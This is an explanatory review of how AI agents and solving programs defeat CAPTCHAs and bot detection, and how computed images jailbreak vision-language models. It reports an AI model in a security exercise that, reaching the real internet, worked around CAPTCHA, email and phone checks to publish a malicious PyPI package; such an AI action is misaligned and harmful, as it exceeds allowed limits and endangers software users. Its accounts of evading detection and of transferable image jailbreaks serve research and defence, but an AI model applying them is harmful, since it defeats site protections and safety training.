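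By 2026 a program could pass reCAPTCHA without a browsing history, cookies or a Google account. Sivakorn and Gottlieb started every session in a new browser with none of these, so that Google would always show puzzles. They used two free models that run on an ordinary laptop and had no training on CAPTCHAs. The models solved only 58% of the nine-picture puzzles and 43.5% of the 16-square ones in offline tests, yet the complete program passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions. This is possible because the program can retry. A program that solves 58% of puzzles has about a 93% chance of solving at least one of three, although reCAPTCHA sometimes requires several correct answers in a row.

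Vision and reputation can therefore partly substitute for each other, because a trusted browser gets fewer puzzles and a program with adequate vision can solve the puzzles an untrusted browser gets. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also beat reCAPTCHA by giving plain-language instructions to a commercial AI assistant, so an attacker no longer needs to know how to program.

### Scores and background checks

Google released reCAPTCHA v3 in October 2018. It returns a score between 0 (probably a bot) and 1 (probably a person) without showing the visitor a puzzle. The default threshold is 0.5. Each website decides how to use the score, and may respond to a low one by blocking the visitor or showing a picture puzzle.

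This approach is now more common than picture puzzles, at least on pages outsiders can inspect. Ousat and colleagues searched the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found one of four major services on 35,786 of them. Of these, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, 25% used v2, 5% used Cloudflare's Turnstile, and 3% used hCaptcha, which still relies partly on puzzles.

Turnstile, which Cloudflare introduced in 2022, also avoids pictures. According to United Nations University, it relies on browser fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by its technical details, and on cryptographic puzzles. The visitor's computer solves the puzzles automatically. This is a form of proof of work, in which a sender spends computing time on every request. One visitor hardly notices the delay, but the computing time adds up for an attacker who sends a million requests.

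Proof of work can't distinguish people from programs, since a computer does the work either way, and it costs attackers little. If a cryptographic puzzle takes half a second and an hour of rented computing costs 5 cents, a million requests cost about $7. At the 2010 price, paid workers would charge about $1,000 to solve a million CAPTCHAs. For a million puzzles to cost that much, each would have to take 72 seconds, which few visitors would tolerate.

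Ousat and colleagues used their own websites to test the seven solving services, running 100 trials of each service on each type of defence it supported. They counted a trial as a success only if the company behind the defence accepted the result.

| Defence | Services that support it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2, both versions | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile, both versions | 6 of 7 | 100% |
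| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3, score above 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63%, average 23% |

A worker can solve a picture puzzle for someone else but can't as easily supply the history of the browser that requested it. That probably explains why the services did so much worse on reCAPTCHA v3. Still, the most successful one charges at most $3.00 per 1,000. Even if customers also had to pay for its failures, 1,000 accepted results would cost less than $5.

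### What makes a program look trustworthy

An AI agent that controls its own browser can supply the missing history. Ousat and colleagues tested this with four open-source agents, which use a language model to read web pages and decide what to click. Each agent tried to log in from four kinds of browser. The table shows how many of the four agents got past each defence in at least 18 of 20 trials. The others never got past it.

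| Browser | reCAPTCHA v3 | Invisible reCAPTCHA v2 | Invisible Turnstile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own automated browser | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary Chrome, no account | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary Chrome, new Google account | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary Chrome, established Google account | 4 | 2 | 3 |

On reCAPTCHA v3, every agent scored 0.1 without the established account and the browsing data that came with it, while successful runs that had both scored between 0.7 and 1.0. A newly created account did not help. Turnstile responded more to whether the browser was genuine and how the agent operated it. The one agent that never passed Turnstile clicked without moving the mouse pointer.

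The choice of language model hardly affected the scores. When the researchers gave two of the agents different models, every completed login scored at least 0.9. The share of logins completed varied from 55% to 99%, but only because some combinations of agent and model failed to finish filling in the form.

Earlier researchers had beaten reCAPTCHA v3 by training programs to move the mouse as people do, with success rates of up to 99.6%. This took a lot of training, in one case over months of real interaction. Using an established account requires no such training, and an attacker who obtains one can reuse it for many attempts. But Ousat and colleagues did not measure how many times an account can be reused before it stops working. They made at most 100 attempts with each combination of agent and model, all on their own sites. Google might notice an account that logged in to thousands of unrelated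 services.

It may have become harder for an attacker to pass as a trusted user. In the 2016 experiment an attacker could create thousands of valid cookies, while in the 2026 experiment even a new account in a genuine browser failed. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different methods and different versions of reCAPTCHA.

### A stalled model and a vendor's benchmark

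Two observations from the autumn of 2026 seem to conflict on how well CAPTCHAs stop AI. In September, Anthropic published an analysis and full transcript of a security exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a simulated company, but a configuration error gave it access to the real internet. The model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and needed an account to do so.

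*AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that a model could not solve a CAPTCHA during a sign-up process. A press account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a puzzle in which the model had to pick the shape that did not match the others. The model kept re-examining the same images and its own conclusions until the challenge expired.

The CAPTCHA delayed the model but did not keep it out, since the model eventually registered and published three versions of the package. Other checks also slowed it. According to Anthropic's timeline, it spent roughly 200 actions trying email providers and about 260 more looking mainly for a phone number before it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

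Slow reasoning may be part of the problem. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, GPT-5 also did poorly on reCAPTCHA v2 because its long reasoning exceeded the time limit. A faster model could finish in time even if it were no better at recognizing images. Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of a browser game made of CAPTCHA-like puzzles.

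The other observation comes from Roundtable, a company that sells a bot detector called Proof of Human. In an October benchmark, AI agents mostly passed hCaptcha and Turnstile, while reCAPTCHA v3 caught most of them. Roundtable competes with all three, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

An earlier edition, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, used a method with several weaknesses. Roundtable ran 150 automated sessions against each of five detectors, a third of them with AI agents and the rest with simpler bots and browser tools. Its own product ranked first, detecting over 86% of the sessions, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha. Turnstile was among the last. The test included no human visitors, so a detector that flagged everyone would have scored 100%. The bots all ran on their default settings, with no adjustments to evade a particular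 detector.

hCaptcha's score in that edition also depended on whether the agents were willing to try. If hCaptcha showed a puzzle and the agent didn't solve it, Roundtable counted the agent as caught. Many agents refuse to attempt CAPTCHAs, but most could easily solve these when they did. hCaptcha could therefore drop from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom simply because newer agents refuse less often.

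The result for reCAPTCHA v3 fits the experiments by Ousat and colleagues, in which v3 rejected every agent that lacked an established account. It does not mean that v3 can recognise AI agents in general, because Roundtable itself had reported in *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* that v3 failed to detect agents, including OpenAI's Operator, in real browser environments.

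The transcript and the benchmark are therefore compatible. One model in one run struggled with a picture puzzle, and agents on default settings often failed a check without pictures. Ousat and colleagues' results are better evidence about determined attackers, because they changed one condition at a time and verified every outcome with the company behind the defence.

### Bots that nobody counts

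Records from working websites look more favourable to the defenders. *Why we use CAPTCHAs* (Ullrich, 2026) reviews several months of Turnstile on a few pages of Ullrich's site. Only one of about 300 requests passed, and Ullrich concluded that 99.7% came from bots. He acknowledged that people can fail too, and noted a false positive on the login page. The one visitor who passed might also have been a bot.

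Ullrich's figure is consistent with the solving services' 100% success rate against Turnstile. Most automated traffic probably comes from simple programs that visit every page they can find, and their owners will not pay even a tenth of a cent to get into a particular site. A weak test can stop nearly all of this traffic while barely hindering someone who wants to get into that site. Pass rates from a live site mix the two groups in unknown proportions.

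Bots that pass as human are also the hardest to count, because detection systems can measure only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026). eBay's recorded pass rate of 98.5% in 2009 has the same problem, since some of the correct answers may have come from workers paid by spammers.

Operators have better data but seldom share it. hCaptcha (2026) argues from its own attack records that its CAPTCHAs still work because they slow attackers down and raise their costs. This is plausible and close to what Motoyama and colleagues concluded, but outsiders can't check the figures, and hCaptcha sells the product. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) notes that outside researchers can't see checks that run on an operator's own servers, so the counts in their surveys are minimums. There is also no record of the attacks that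 CAPTCHAs prevented by making them unprofitable.

### From perception to identity

Despite these gaps, the evidence mainly suggests that operators began to rely more on accounts, browsers and behaviour to decide whether a visitor was human, and kept some picture puzzles as a fallback. They did not find a kind of picture that people could read but programs could not.

The picture puzzles escalated as programs learned to read distorted text, operators switched to photographs, and programs learned to recognise those too. Solving 1,000 CAPTCHAs cost about $1 in 2010 and between $0.10 and $5.00 in 2026, which gives no sign of convergence. Public prices are a reasonable guide even without operators' private data, because a service that could not solve CAPTCHAs would lose its customers.

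It is less clear what will happen with checks that rely on an account's history. An established account costs more than a solved puzzle, but attackers can buy one, steal one or build one over time. Ousat and colleagues recommend making trust harder to transfer through device attestation, in which a phone or computer provides cryptographic evidence that a request comes from a genuine device. Google's Play Integrity and Apple's DeviceCheck already offer such checks. An attacker would then need many real devices, though an AI agent could still operate each one.

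Attestation might also help operators handle legitimate agents. Ousat and colleagues suggest researching a secret that a user would give only to an identified agent, so that a website could recognise the agent's user. The operator would then no longer need to check whether a person is present, which was the original purpose of a CAPTCHA.

Identity checks also exclude different people than picture puzzles do. Someone with poor eyesight may fail a puzzle, while a risk score works against people who delete their cookies or have never had a Google account. Plesner and colleagues warn that these people could lose access to important services. This risk is one reason many websites still keep the picture puzzle as a fallback.

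## Experiments with adversarial perturbations as CAPTCHAs

Websites that still use picture CAPTCHAs could try to make the pictures harder for programs but not for people. Warping and crowding the letters in text CAPTCHAs hindered both. In principle, a website operator can compute an adversarial perturbation that makes a particular model misclassify a photograph of a bus while visitors still see a bus. The operator is then altering images as a jailbreaker does, and whoever runs the solving program, like the owner of a VLM, needs a model that withstands the change.

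### DeepCAPTCHA

*No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!* (Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2017) presents a test based on this idea. The visitor sees a perturbed photograph above a set of small unaltered ones, and clicks the small one that shows the same kind of object. The perturbation makes a neural network trained on 1,000 kinds of object misclassify the photograph with at least 80% confidence. In one example, the network labeled a Shetland sheepdog as a tandem bicycle.

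The researchers first found that a solver could easily remove ordinary perturbations. On black-and-white pictures of digits, turning every pixel fully black or white undid 97.6% of perturbations from the fast gradient sign method. Perturbations on colour photographs were harder to remove, but a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, still restored the correct label in 61% of cases.

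They therefore built the filter into the generator. The program computes a perturbation, applies the filter to the result and checks whether the network now recognises the object. If it does, the program strengthens the perturbation and tries again. This took about one second per picture.

In tests on 1,000 of these pictures, none of seven filters restored the correct label more than 0.3% of the time. The perturbations also transferred to three networks that the generator had not used, which classified 56% to 61% of the unaltered photographs correctly but at most 0.1% of the perturbed ones.

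These rates count only the network's first choice among 1,000 classes, while a solver has to choose only among the small pictures on the screen. With 12 pictures, a random guess is right 8.3% of the time, so the 0.3% figure is not an upper limit on the pass rate. A solver could do better than guessing by comparing the network's scores for those 12 classes alone, because a perturbation that pushes the true class out of first place may still leave it above all eleven wrong answers.

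People picked the right answer 86.7% of the time when there were 12 options. To keep the success rate of random guessing below 1.5%, Osadchy and colleagues proposed setting two challenges in a row. Random guessing would then succeed 0.7% of the time, and people would pass about 75% of the time, a rate that only just met the researchers' minimum for usability.

They also tried retraining the solver over five rounds. In each round, they computed 2,000 new perturbed photographs against the current network, then trained it on all the perturbed photographs so far along with unaltered ones. The retrained networks still misclassified every newly computed perturbed photograph and, on average, 92.3% of those from earlier rounds. But the five rounds supplied only about ten perturbed photographs for each kind of object, so a solver with more data might have learned much more.

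Osadchy and colleagues expected the operator to keep its advantage because it already knows what each photograph shows, while the solver's owner would have to pay people to label the perturbed ones. But these labels were never very expensive. At $1 per 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs, 100 labels for each of the 1,000 kinds of object would have cost about $100.

### Perturbed digits and photographs

*Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested perturbations on both text and photographs. A simple neural network read the text CAPTCHAs, each made of four handwritten digits, correctly 95.9% of the time. A standard perturbation with a limit on how much any pixel could change reduced this to zero. Smoothing the image and then converting it to black and white brought accuracy back to 94.2%, because a solver needs only the shapes of the digits and can discard everything else.

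The researchers then looked for a perturbation that would survive this cleaning. They used a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Their program altered the edges of the digits throughout the image by changing the fine patterns, without touching the coarse ones that carry the basic shapes. They also no longer required the change to be invisible, only small enough for people to tolerate.

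None of five solvers read more than 0.01% of the new CAPTCHAs without cleaning the images first. Smoothing the images and converting them to black and white raised the best solver's success rate to 38.5%.

Retraining the solver helped more. The researchers trained one on digits with perturbations computed against two networks the operator had not used, and it passed 21% to 28% of the tests, depending on the type of perturbation. Adding examples computed against the operator's own network raised the pass rate to between 39% and 49%. Before retraining, the same kind of solver had scored zero, even when the images were converted to black and white.

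Shi and colleagues concluded that their CAPTCHAs resisted these methods, partly because a real solver's owner would have to guess how the operator had computed the perturbations. But the lower range is already for an owner who doesn't know which network the operator used, and a 21% pass rate is far above the 1% at which Bursztein and colleagues counted a scheme as broken. With the perturbations, a solver needed about four times as many attempts per success, which matters little when an attempt costs almost nothing.

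Photographs gave the operator more protection, because a solver can't reduce them to black and white without losing useful information. One network classified 63.8% of unaltered photographs correctly. When photographs were perturbed against a different network, it classified at most 33.1% correctly, even with the most helpful filter. When they were perturbed against the solver's own network, accuracy stayed below 5% even with filtering. Shi and colleagues did not retrain solvers on perturbed photographs, because it would have taken too much computing.

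To beat perturbed CAPTCHAs, Na and colleagues proposed a solver that learns incrementally from a small dataset. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) notes that solvers can also use general defences against adversarial examples. However, anyone building a solver still needed correct labels for the perturbed images and usually had to get them from people.

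### A solver that labels its own training pictures

A VLM can now provide those labels. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) built a reCAPTCHA v2 solver that combines Plesner and colleagues' small image classifier, which takes about 4 milliseconds per picture, with an open-weight VLM with 7 billion parameters, which takes 225 milliseconds. The solver uses the VLM when the classifier's confidence is below 70% or when the target is a kind of object the classifier was not trained to recognize, such as boats.

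On unaltered pictures of 16 kinds of object, the combination was right 85.4% of the time and used the VLM for 30% of pictures. It also passed all 100 sessions in a live test on Google's demonstration page. The perturbation experiments used stored pictures, and Salman and Bicakci acted as the operator.

They perturbed each picture separately with ten steps of PGD at ε = 4/255, computed against the published classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83.1% to zero, but the VLM's accuracy on the same pictures fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%.

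They then retrained the classifier on perturbed pictures and their originals, using either the VLM's labels or the true ones. The true labels stand in for a much more capable and expensive VLM.

| Perturbed training pictures | Perturbed test pictures, VLM's labels | Perturbed test pictures, true labels | Unaltered test pictures, VLM's labels | Unaltered test pictures, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
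| 442 | 27.8% | 32.6% | 72.1% | 80.4% |
| 897 | 47.8% | 57.4% | 74.0% | 80.4% |
| 1,794 | 57.0% | 66.8% | 72.5% | 80.1% |
| 10,790 | 65.0% | 71.0% | 73.1% | 77.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 1,800 or so pictures, which a solver would see in about 200 puzzles. Each puzzle took about 17 seconds in the live test, so one copy of the solver could collect those pictures in an hour. Because of the VLM's labeling mistakes, accuracy on perturbed pictures was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than with true labels.

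The test pictures were not among the training pictures, so the classifier had not just memorised them. But their perturbations were computed against the original classifier, so the 65.0% measures how well the retrained classifier withstands the old attack on new pictures. An attack computed against the retrained classifier could be much more effective.

### A simulated year of monthly attacks

Salman and Bicakci next let the operator respond. In each of 12 simulated months, the operator trains its own copy of the solver's classifier and computes new perturbations against the copy. The solver then receives the new pictures, relabels them and retrains.

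The operator knows the published classifier, the training data and the training procedure, but not the labels the VLM assigns or the order in which the solver trains on its pictures. That order affects the final weights because training uses small batches.

The researchers compared four solvers. Each used either true labels or the VLM's labels, and trained in either the same batch order as the operator's copy or a different one. The table gives each solver's accuracy on perturbed pictures before and after it retrained, averaged over the year. The last column shows how closely the solver's gradients matched those of the operator's copy in the final month.

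| Labels | Batch order | Before retraining | After retraining | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Same as the copy | 28.4% | 60.1% | 0.42 |
| True | Different | 52.9% | 64.2% | 0.07 |
| VLM's, about 70% correct | Same as the copy | 58.2% | 62.3% | 0.02 |
| VLM's, about 70% correct | Different | 58.9% | 62.3% | not given |

All four solvers recovered to between 60% and 64% accuracy, but they differed widely in how well they withstood a new attack before retraining. The solver trained with true labels and the same batch order as the operator's copy was nearly identical to it and did worst. Changing only the batch order raised its accuracy under a new attack by more than 24 points. Using the VLM's labels had a similar effect, because their errors led the solver to learn something slightly different from the copy. With those labels, changing the batch order as well added almost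 nothing.

### Why a copy's perturbations may fail on the solver

Salman and Bicakci attribute these differences to gradient alignment. If two models have similar gradients for the same picture, a change that misleads one tends to mislead the other. Researchers usually measure alignment as the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

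A simple approximation shows why this matters. Suppose the operator moves a picture a small distance $r$ in the direction that raises the copy's loss fastest. The solver's loss then rises by about

$$r\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $g$ is the solver's own gradient, $\lVert g\rVert$ is its length and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. With direct access to the solver, the operator could follow $g$ itself and raise the loss by $r\,\lVert g\rVert$. An alignment of 0.42 therefore gives the operator about 42% of the effect of a direct attack, and an alignment of 0.02 gives about 2%. These percentages are only rough for PGD, which does not follow the gradient exactly.

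As expected, the solver with the highest alignment had the lowest accuracy, and the one with the lowest alignment was more accurate than the other two with reported alignment values. This support is encouraging but limited, because there are only three alignment values, all from the final month, while the accuracies are averages over the year.

The earlier CAPTCHA experiments are also a reason not to rely on low alignment. DeepCAPTCHA's perturbations defeated networks with different designs that had not been used to compute them. One likely reason is that the perturbations were strong. Osadchy and colleagues kept increasing the perturbation until the filter failed, and Shi and colleagues attributed their own good transfer partly to using as much perturbation as people would tolerate. Salman and Bicakci's operator changed each pixel value by at most four levels, but a real operator could use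 larger changes as long as visitors could still recognise what the images showed.

### How durable the recovery is

Salman and Bicakci conclude that the operator's attacks set the solver back only temporarily, and that using a cheap VLM makes the solver at least as resistant to new attacks as perfect labels would. Their results support these conclusions for the operator they simulated, but that operator was weak in several ways.

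The perturbations targeted only the small classifier. The VLM's fall from 78.7% to 75.0% was a side effect, so it does not show how the VLM would do under a direct attack. The VLM's weights are public, so an operator who suspected that solvers used it could compute perturbations against both models at once. If the VLM then mislabelled most pictures, retraining the classifier on those labels would teach it the errors the operator chose.

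The operator could also have prepared its copy better. If it knew which VLM the solver used, it could run that VLM on the same pictures and reproduce many of its labelling mistakes, removing some of the protection they provide. It could also train several copies with different batch orders and look for perturbations that fool all of them. Neither measure is certain to work, but an adaptive attacker would naturally try both.

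Direct access to the solver's network makes a large difference. In Osadchy and colleagues' experiment, the operator computed new perturbations against the retrained network itself and fooled it every time. In Salman and Bicakci's experiment, the operator had only a copy, and the solvers still classified an average of 28% to 59% of newly perturbed pictures correctly. The studies also used different networks, amounts of training data and perturbation strengths, so access may not explain the whole gap.

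Every new attack reduced the solvers' accuracy at least somewhat, even without direct access. The yearly averages don't show the months when accuracy fell almost to zero before retraining. After retraining, the solvers still misread more than a third of perturbed pictures, and their averages stayed well below the 83.1% that the original classifier scored on unaltered ones.

Retraining the solver on 10,790 perturbed pictures with the VLM's labels also lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by about ten points, to 73.1%. With true labels the loss was only about five points, so a better VLM would reduce it. An operator can cause this loss even if the solver eventually learns to read the perturbed pictures.

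It is also unclear how much of the monthly recovery would carry over to new pictures. Salman and Bicakci do not say whether the pictures they used to measure accuracy after each month's retraining were new to the solver. If they reused the training pictures, the 60% to 64% figures are too optimistic. The scores are some evidence that they did not, because a network that had just trained on the correct labels for those pictures would usually get far more than 64% of them right. In either case, the "after" figures measure accuracy against an attack the solver has already trained on, so the next month's "before" figure is a better guide to the CAPTCHA's security.

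Until it was retrained, the solver could also pass pictures to the VLM when its classifier had low confidence. This raised average accuracy under new attacks from 58.2% to 70.2% for the solver that used the VLM's labels and the copy's batch order. It worked only because the classifier was trained with slightly softened labels to keep it from becoming overconfident. Without softened labels, the classifier passed on only 4% of attacked pictures, compared with 29% to 46% with them.

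The VLM alone did better than the retrained classifier, with about 75% accuracy on perturbed pictures. A solver's owner could send all nine pictures in a puzzle to the VLM, which would take about two seconds. Retraining mainly restores the solver's speed, and a two-second delay is hardly a barrier. To stop such a solver, an operator has to make the VLM fail. Wang and colleagues came closer to that with their eye-clicking puzzle, which changed the task rather than perturbing the pictures.

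### The VLM's owner in the solver's place

Like the CAPTCHA solver, a VLM's owner can collect altered images that have worked against the model, retrain on them and expect the model to resist similar ones. But the next attacker will compute a new perturbation against the retrained model or the closest available copy, so the retraining will not have prepared the model for that attack.

How unprepared the model is depends on what the attacker can copy. If the weights are public, the attacker has an exact copy and is in the same position as DeepCAPTCHA's operator, whose new perturbations always worked. If the weights are private, training details that outsiders can't reproduce may lower gradient alignment and make attacks less likely to transfer. Salman and Bicakci's results suggest that even small differences can help against weak perturbations, but a jailbreaker who works in private can use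 strong ones.

The owner also needs a much lower failure rate than the solver, which can request another puzzle when it fails. If a VLM complied with two in five harmful requests that came with a perturbed image, its owner would consider the defence a failure, but a CAPTCHA solver with the same error rate could still be profitable.

The model's owner also has a harder time collecting examples than a CAPTCHA solver does. A website shows its perturbed pictures to every visitor and reports at once whether an answer was accepted, so a solver soon notices when the perturbations work and can gather hundreds of examples. A jailbreaker can use a successful image a few times and tell nobody. The owner then has to find those images among ordinary traffic and decide which answers should have been refusals. A second model could help with both tasks, as the VLM helped the solver, if the same image does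 not mislead it too. If the attacker runs a downloaded model, the owner never sees the image.

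## Experiments with perturbed images as jailbreaks

An attacker who has a VLM's weights can compute an image that leads the model to comply with a wide range of harmful requests. Researchers first showed this in 2023. Since then they have disagreed mainly about whether such images transfer to other models, which matters most for attacks on private models.

### What the attacker optimises

A jailbreaker wants forbidden content, but nobody can directly calculate how likely an answer is to contain it, because it can take countless forms. Attackers therefore collect a sample of harmful requests, pair each with a compliant answer, and adjust the image to make those answers more likely. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, minimised a loss of this form:

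$$L(x) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{m} \log p_m\left(r_n \mid q_n, x\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q_n$ is the $n$th request, $r_n$ is the compliant answer to it, and $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ gives that answer when given both the request and the image. Only the pixels change, while the models' weights stay fixed. Since one image has to work for every request in the sample, it often works for other requests too, and researchers then call it universal. If the sum covers several models, the image has to work on all of them.

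The formula contains no perturbation budget, though some experimenters add one.

A comparable attack on text adds a string of tokens to the request, and the gradient is only a guide to which replacements are worth trying. An image allows finer changes and has far more possible values. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a 20-token string, drawn from a vocabulary of up to 160,000 tokens, with a 512-by-512-pixel colour image. The string has at most about $10^{104}$ possible values, and the image has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$.

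### White-box attacks

Two papers from 2023, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* by Qi and colleagues and *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* by Carlini and colleagues, gave early demonstrations. Both used VLMs' own gradients to steer them into harmful answers. Qi and colleagues computed an image that made derogatory text more likely, and found that it alone could jailbreak a model on many requests. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the image also made other models' answers more toxic, but it did not fully jailbreak them.

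Schaeffer and colleagues then attacked open VLMs on a much larger scale. They computed images against 30 models, one at a time, and every image jailbroke its target in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. A single image could also jailbreak eight models at once, in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one.

Some of these models may have been easy targets, because turning a safety-trained language model into a VLM can undo part of its safety training. The images still made a large difference. In one experiment, where Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the answers were, the attacked model scored about 87.5%, while similar models scored about 15% without an attack.

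The attacker's choice of target answers also matters. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the method of Qi and colleagues on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests under this attack, compared with 18% without it. A later method that optimises an image and text together raised the rate to 98%. The older method targets derogatory text rather than answers to requests, which may explain why it failed on this model.

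Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, and then needs no perturbed image. Image jailbreaks are therefore a greater concern when the attacker cannot change the model, either because its weights are private or because the attacker is planting an image for someone else's model to read.

### A large search for transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues used more than 40 open VLMs to test whether their images worked on models they had not attacked. Almost nothing transferred. An image computed on one VLM failed on the others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. They then computed images against three different groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it.

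They then looked for transfer where it should have been easiest, between close relatives:

- **Extra training data.** Three VLMs started from the same initial weights as the attacked model and trained on its data plus some more. Their scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, still well short of the attacked model's 87.5%.
- **Longer training.** An image computed on a VLM after one pass through its training data worked less well on later versions of the same model. After three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% for an unattacked model.
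- **A different training order.** One VLM had the same starting weights, but its makers trained its projector alone before training the projector and language model together. The image did not transfer to it at all.

Computing an image against eight close relatives of a target model raised the target's score nearly to the maximum, except when the target was the VLM with the different training order. Attackers can find or make many relatives of a public model, so a company that lightly retrains one and keeps its own version private may be exposed. Attackers have no such relatives of a model trained from scratch and never released. These results fit the CAPTCHA experiments by Salman and Bicakci, in which small differences in training made perturbations computed on a copy much less effective.

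Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that image jailbreaks may transfer poorly because an enormous number of images might jailbreak any given model. If so, the optimiser will probably find one that depends on that model's peculiarities, and adding seven more models to the attack rules out too few such images. They did not claim that transfer is impossible, and on this view attackers might achieve it by restricting the images they search.

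### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

A rival explanation starts from the fact that text jailbreaks do transfer between language models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that attacks on a model's inputs can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations (the vectors it computes on the way to its answer) usually do not.

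They illustrate this with two simple models. The first computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into a vector of $H$ numbers and $w$ is a list of weights. The second computes $(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to the input changes both outputs equally.

If the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to the first model's representation, the output changes by $w\cdot\delta$. Adding the same $\delta$ to the second model's representation changes the output by $w\cdot Q\delta$. Suppose $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best attack of its length on the first model. The effect on the second model, as a fraction of the effect on the first, then has an average size of about

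$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For a vector of 4,096 numbers, this is 1.2%, and the change is as likely to hurt the attacker as to help.

Gupta and colleagues argue that images behave like attacks on representations because each VLM learns its own projector, whereas text reaches every model as ordinary words.

To test the text half of this claim, they took 16 VLMs from the same family that had resisted image transfer. They computed a string of text against two models at a time and added it to harmful requests for the other 14. Success rates on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with one of the two attacked. Text jailbreaks can therefore transfer between VLMs, but because the experiment used no images, it cannot establish why image jailbreaks fail to transfer.

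In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues perturbed the vectors that come out of the projector, optimising them against the language model alone, and these attacks did transfer. They also found that the projectors in different VLMs produced very dissimilar vectors for the same picture. Both findings suggest that the projector is the obstacle to transfer. They apply to VLMs built from a separate vision encoder and language model, and may not extend to models that learn from images and text together from the start.

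### UltraBreak

UltraBreak, an attack that Cui and colleagues published in February 2026, restricts the image in the way Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested might help. The image has to keep working when it is moved, rotated or resized, and the loss penalises speckled patterns. The attack also rewards answers close in meaning to the target answer instead of requiring exact wording.

Cui and colleagues computed their image on Qwen2-VL-7B alone and tried it on other models. They used harmful requests from three standard collections, SafeBench, AdvBench and MM-SafetyBench, and determined whether the model had complied with a classifier built for judging such answers. They tested the commercial models on selections of these requests. For the three small ones, they left out the most harmful requests.

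| Requests | Target models | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | Five open models | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench | Five open models | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Five open models | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| Milder selection | GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.0% | 32.3% |
| SafeBench and AdvBench selection | GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| SafeBench and AdvBench selection | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

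UltraBreak also rewords the request, so some of the gain could come from the new wording. Cui and colleagues checked this on four of the open models by keeping the new wording and removing the image. The models then complied with an average of 41% of SafeBench requests, the same as with no attack. On AdvBench the average was about a quarter, almost entirely because one model, LLaVA-1.6, complied with 91% of the reworded requests. Adding the image raised both averages by more than 30 percentage points, which is good evidence that a computed image can transfer between small open models.

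Removing the restrictions on the image raised compliance on SafeBench from 82% to 90% for the model it was computed on. But average compliance across the other four models fell from 72% to 52% on SafeBench and from 58% to 30% on AdvBench. This supports the idea that too much freedom in computing the image had been preventing transfer.

The image raised GPT-5's compliance by only two percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with the image than without it. All the percentages for these two models are even numbers, which suggests about 50 requests, so GPT-5's rise would amount to one extra answer. Cui and colleagues think the attack transferred poorly mainly because of model size, since in their other tests it transferred better from larger models and to smaller ones. They did not have the computing power to attack a much larger open model, so they could not test whether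 an image computed on one would work on GPT-5.

### The text-anchored attack

In *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in a shared space of vectors, to perturb a picture so that its vector moves closer to the meaning of the harmful request. They compute no gradients through a VLM. The perturbation budget is 8/255. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack succeeded 52.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 68.9% on Google's Gemini and 35.7% on Baidu's ERNIE. The paper does not specify the versions of Gemini and ERNIE.

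These figures look like strong transfer to private models, but they have no baseline without the perturbation. The paper does give one for MiniGPT-4, an older open model:

| Image given to MiniGPT-4 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 45.0% |
| Picture with random noise | 46.0% |
| Picture perturbed by simple matching to the request in CLIP | 18.2% |
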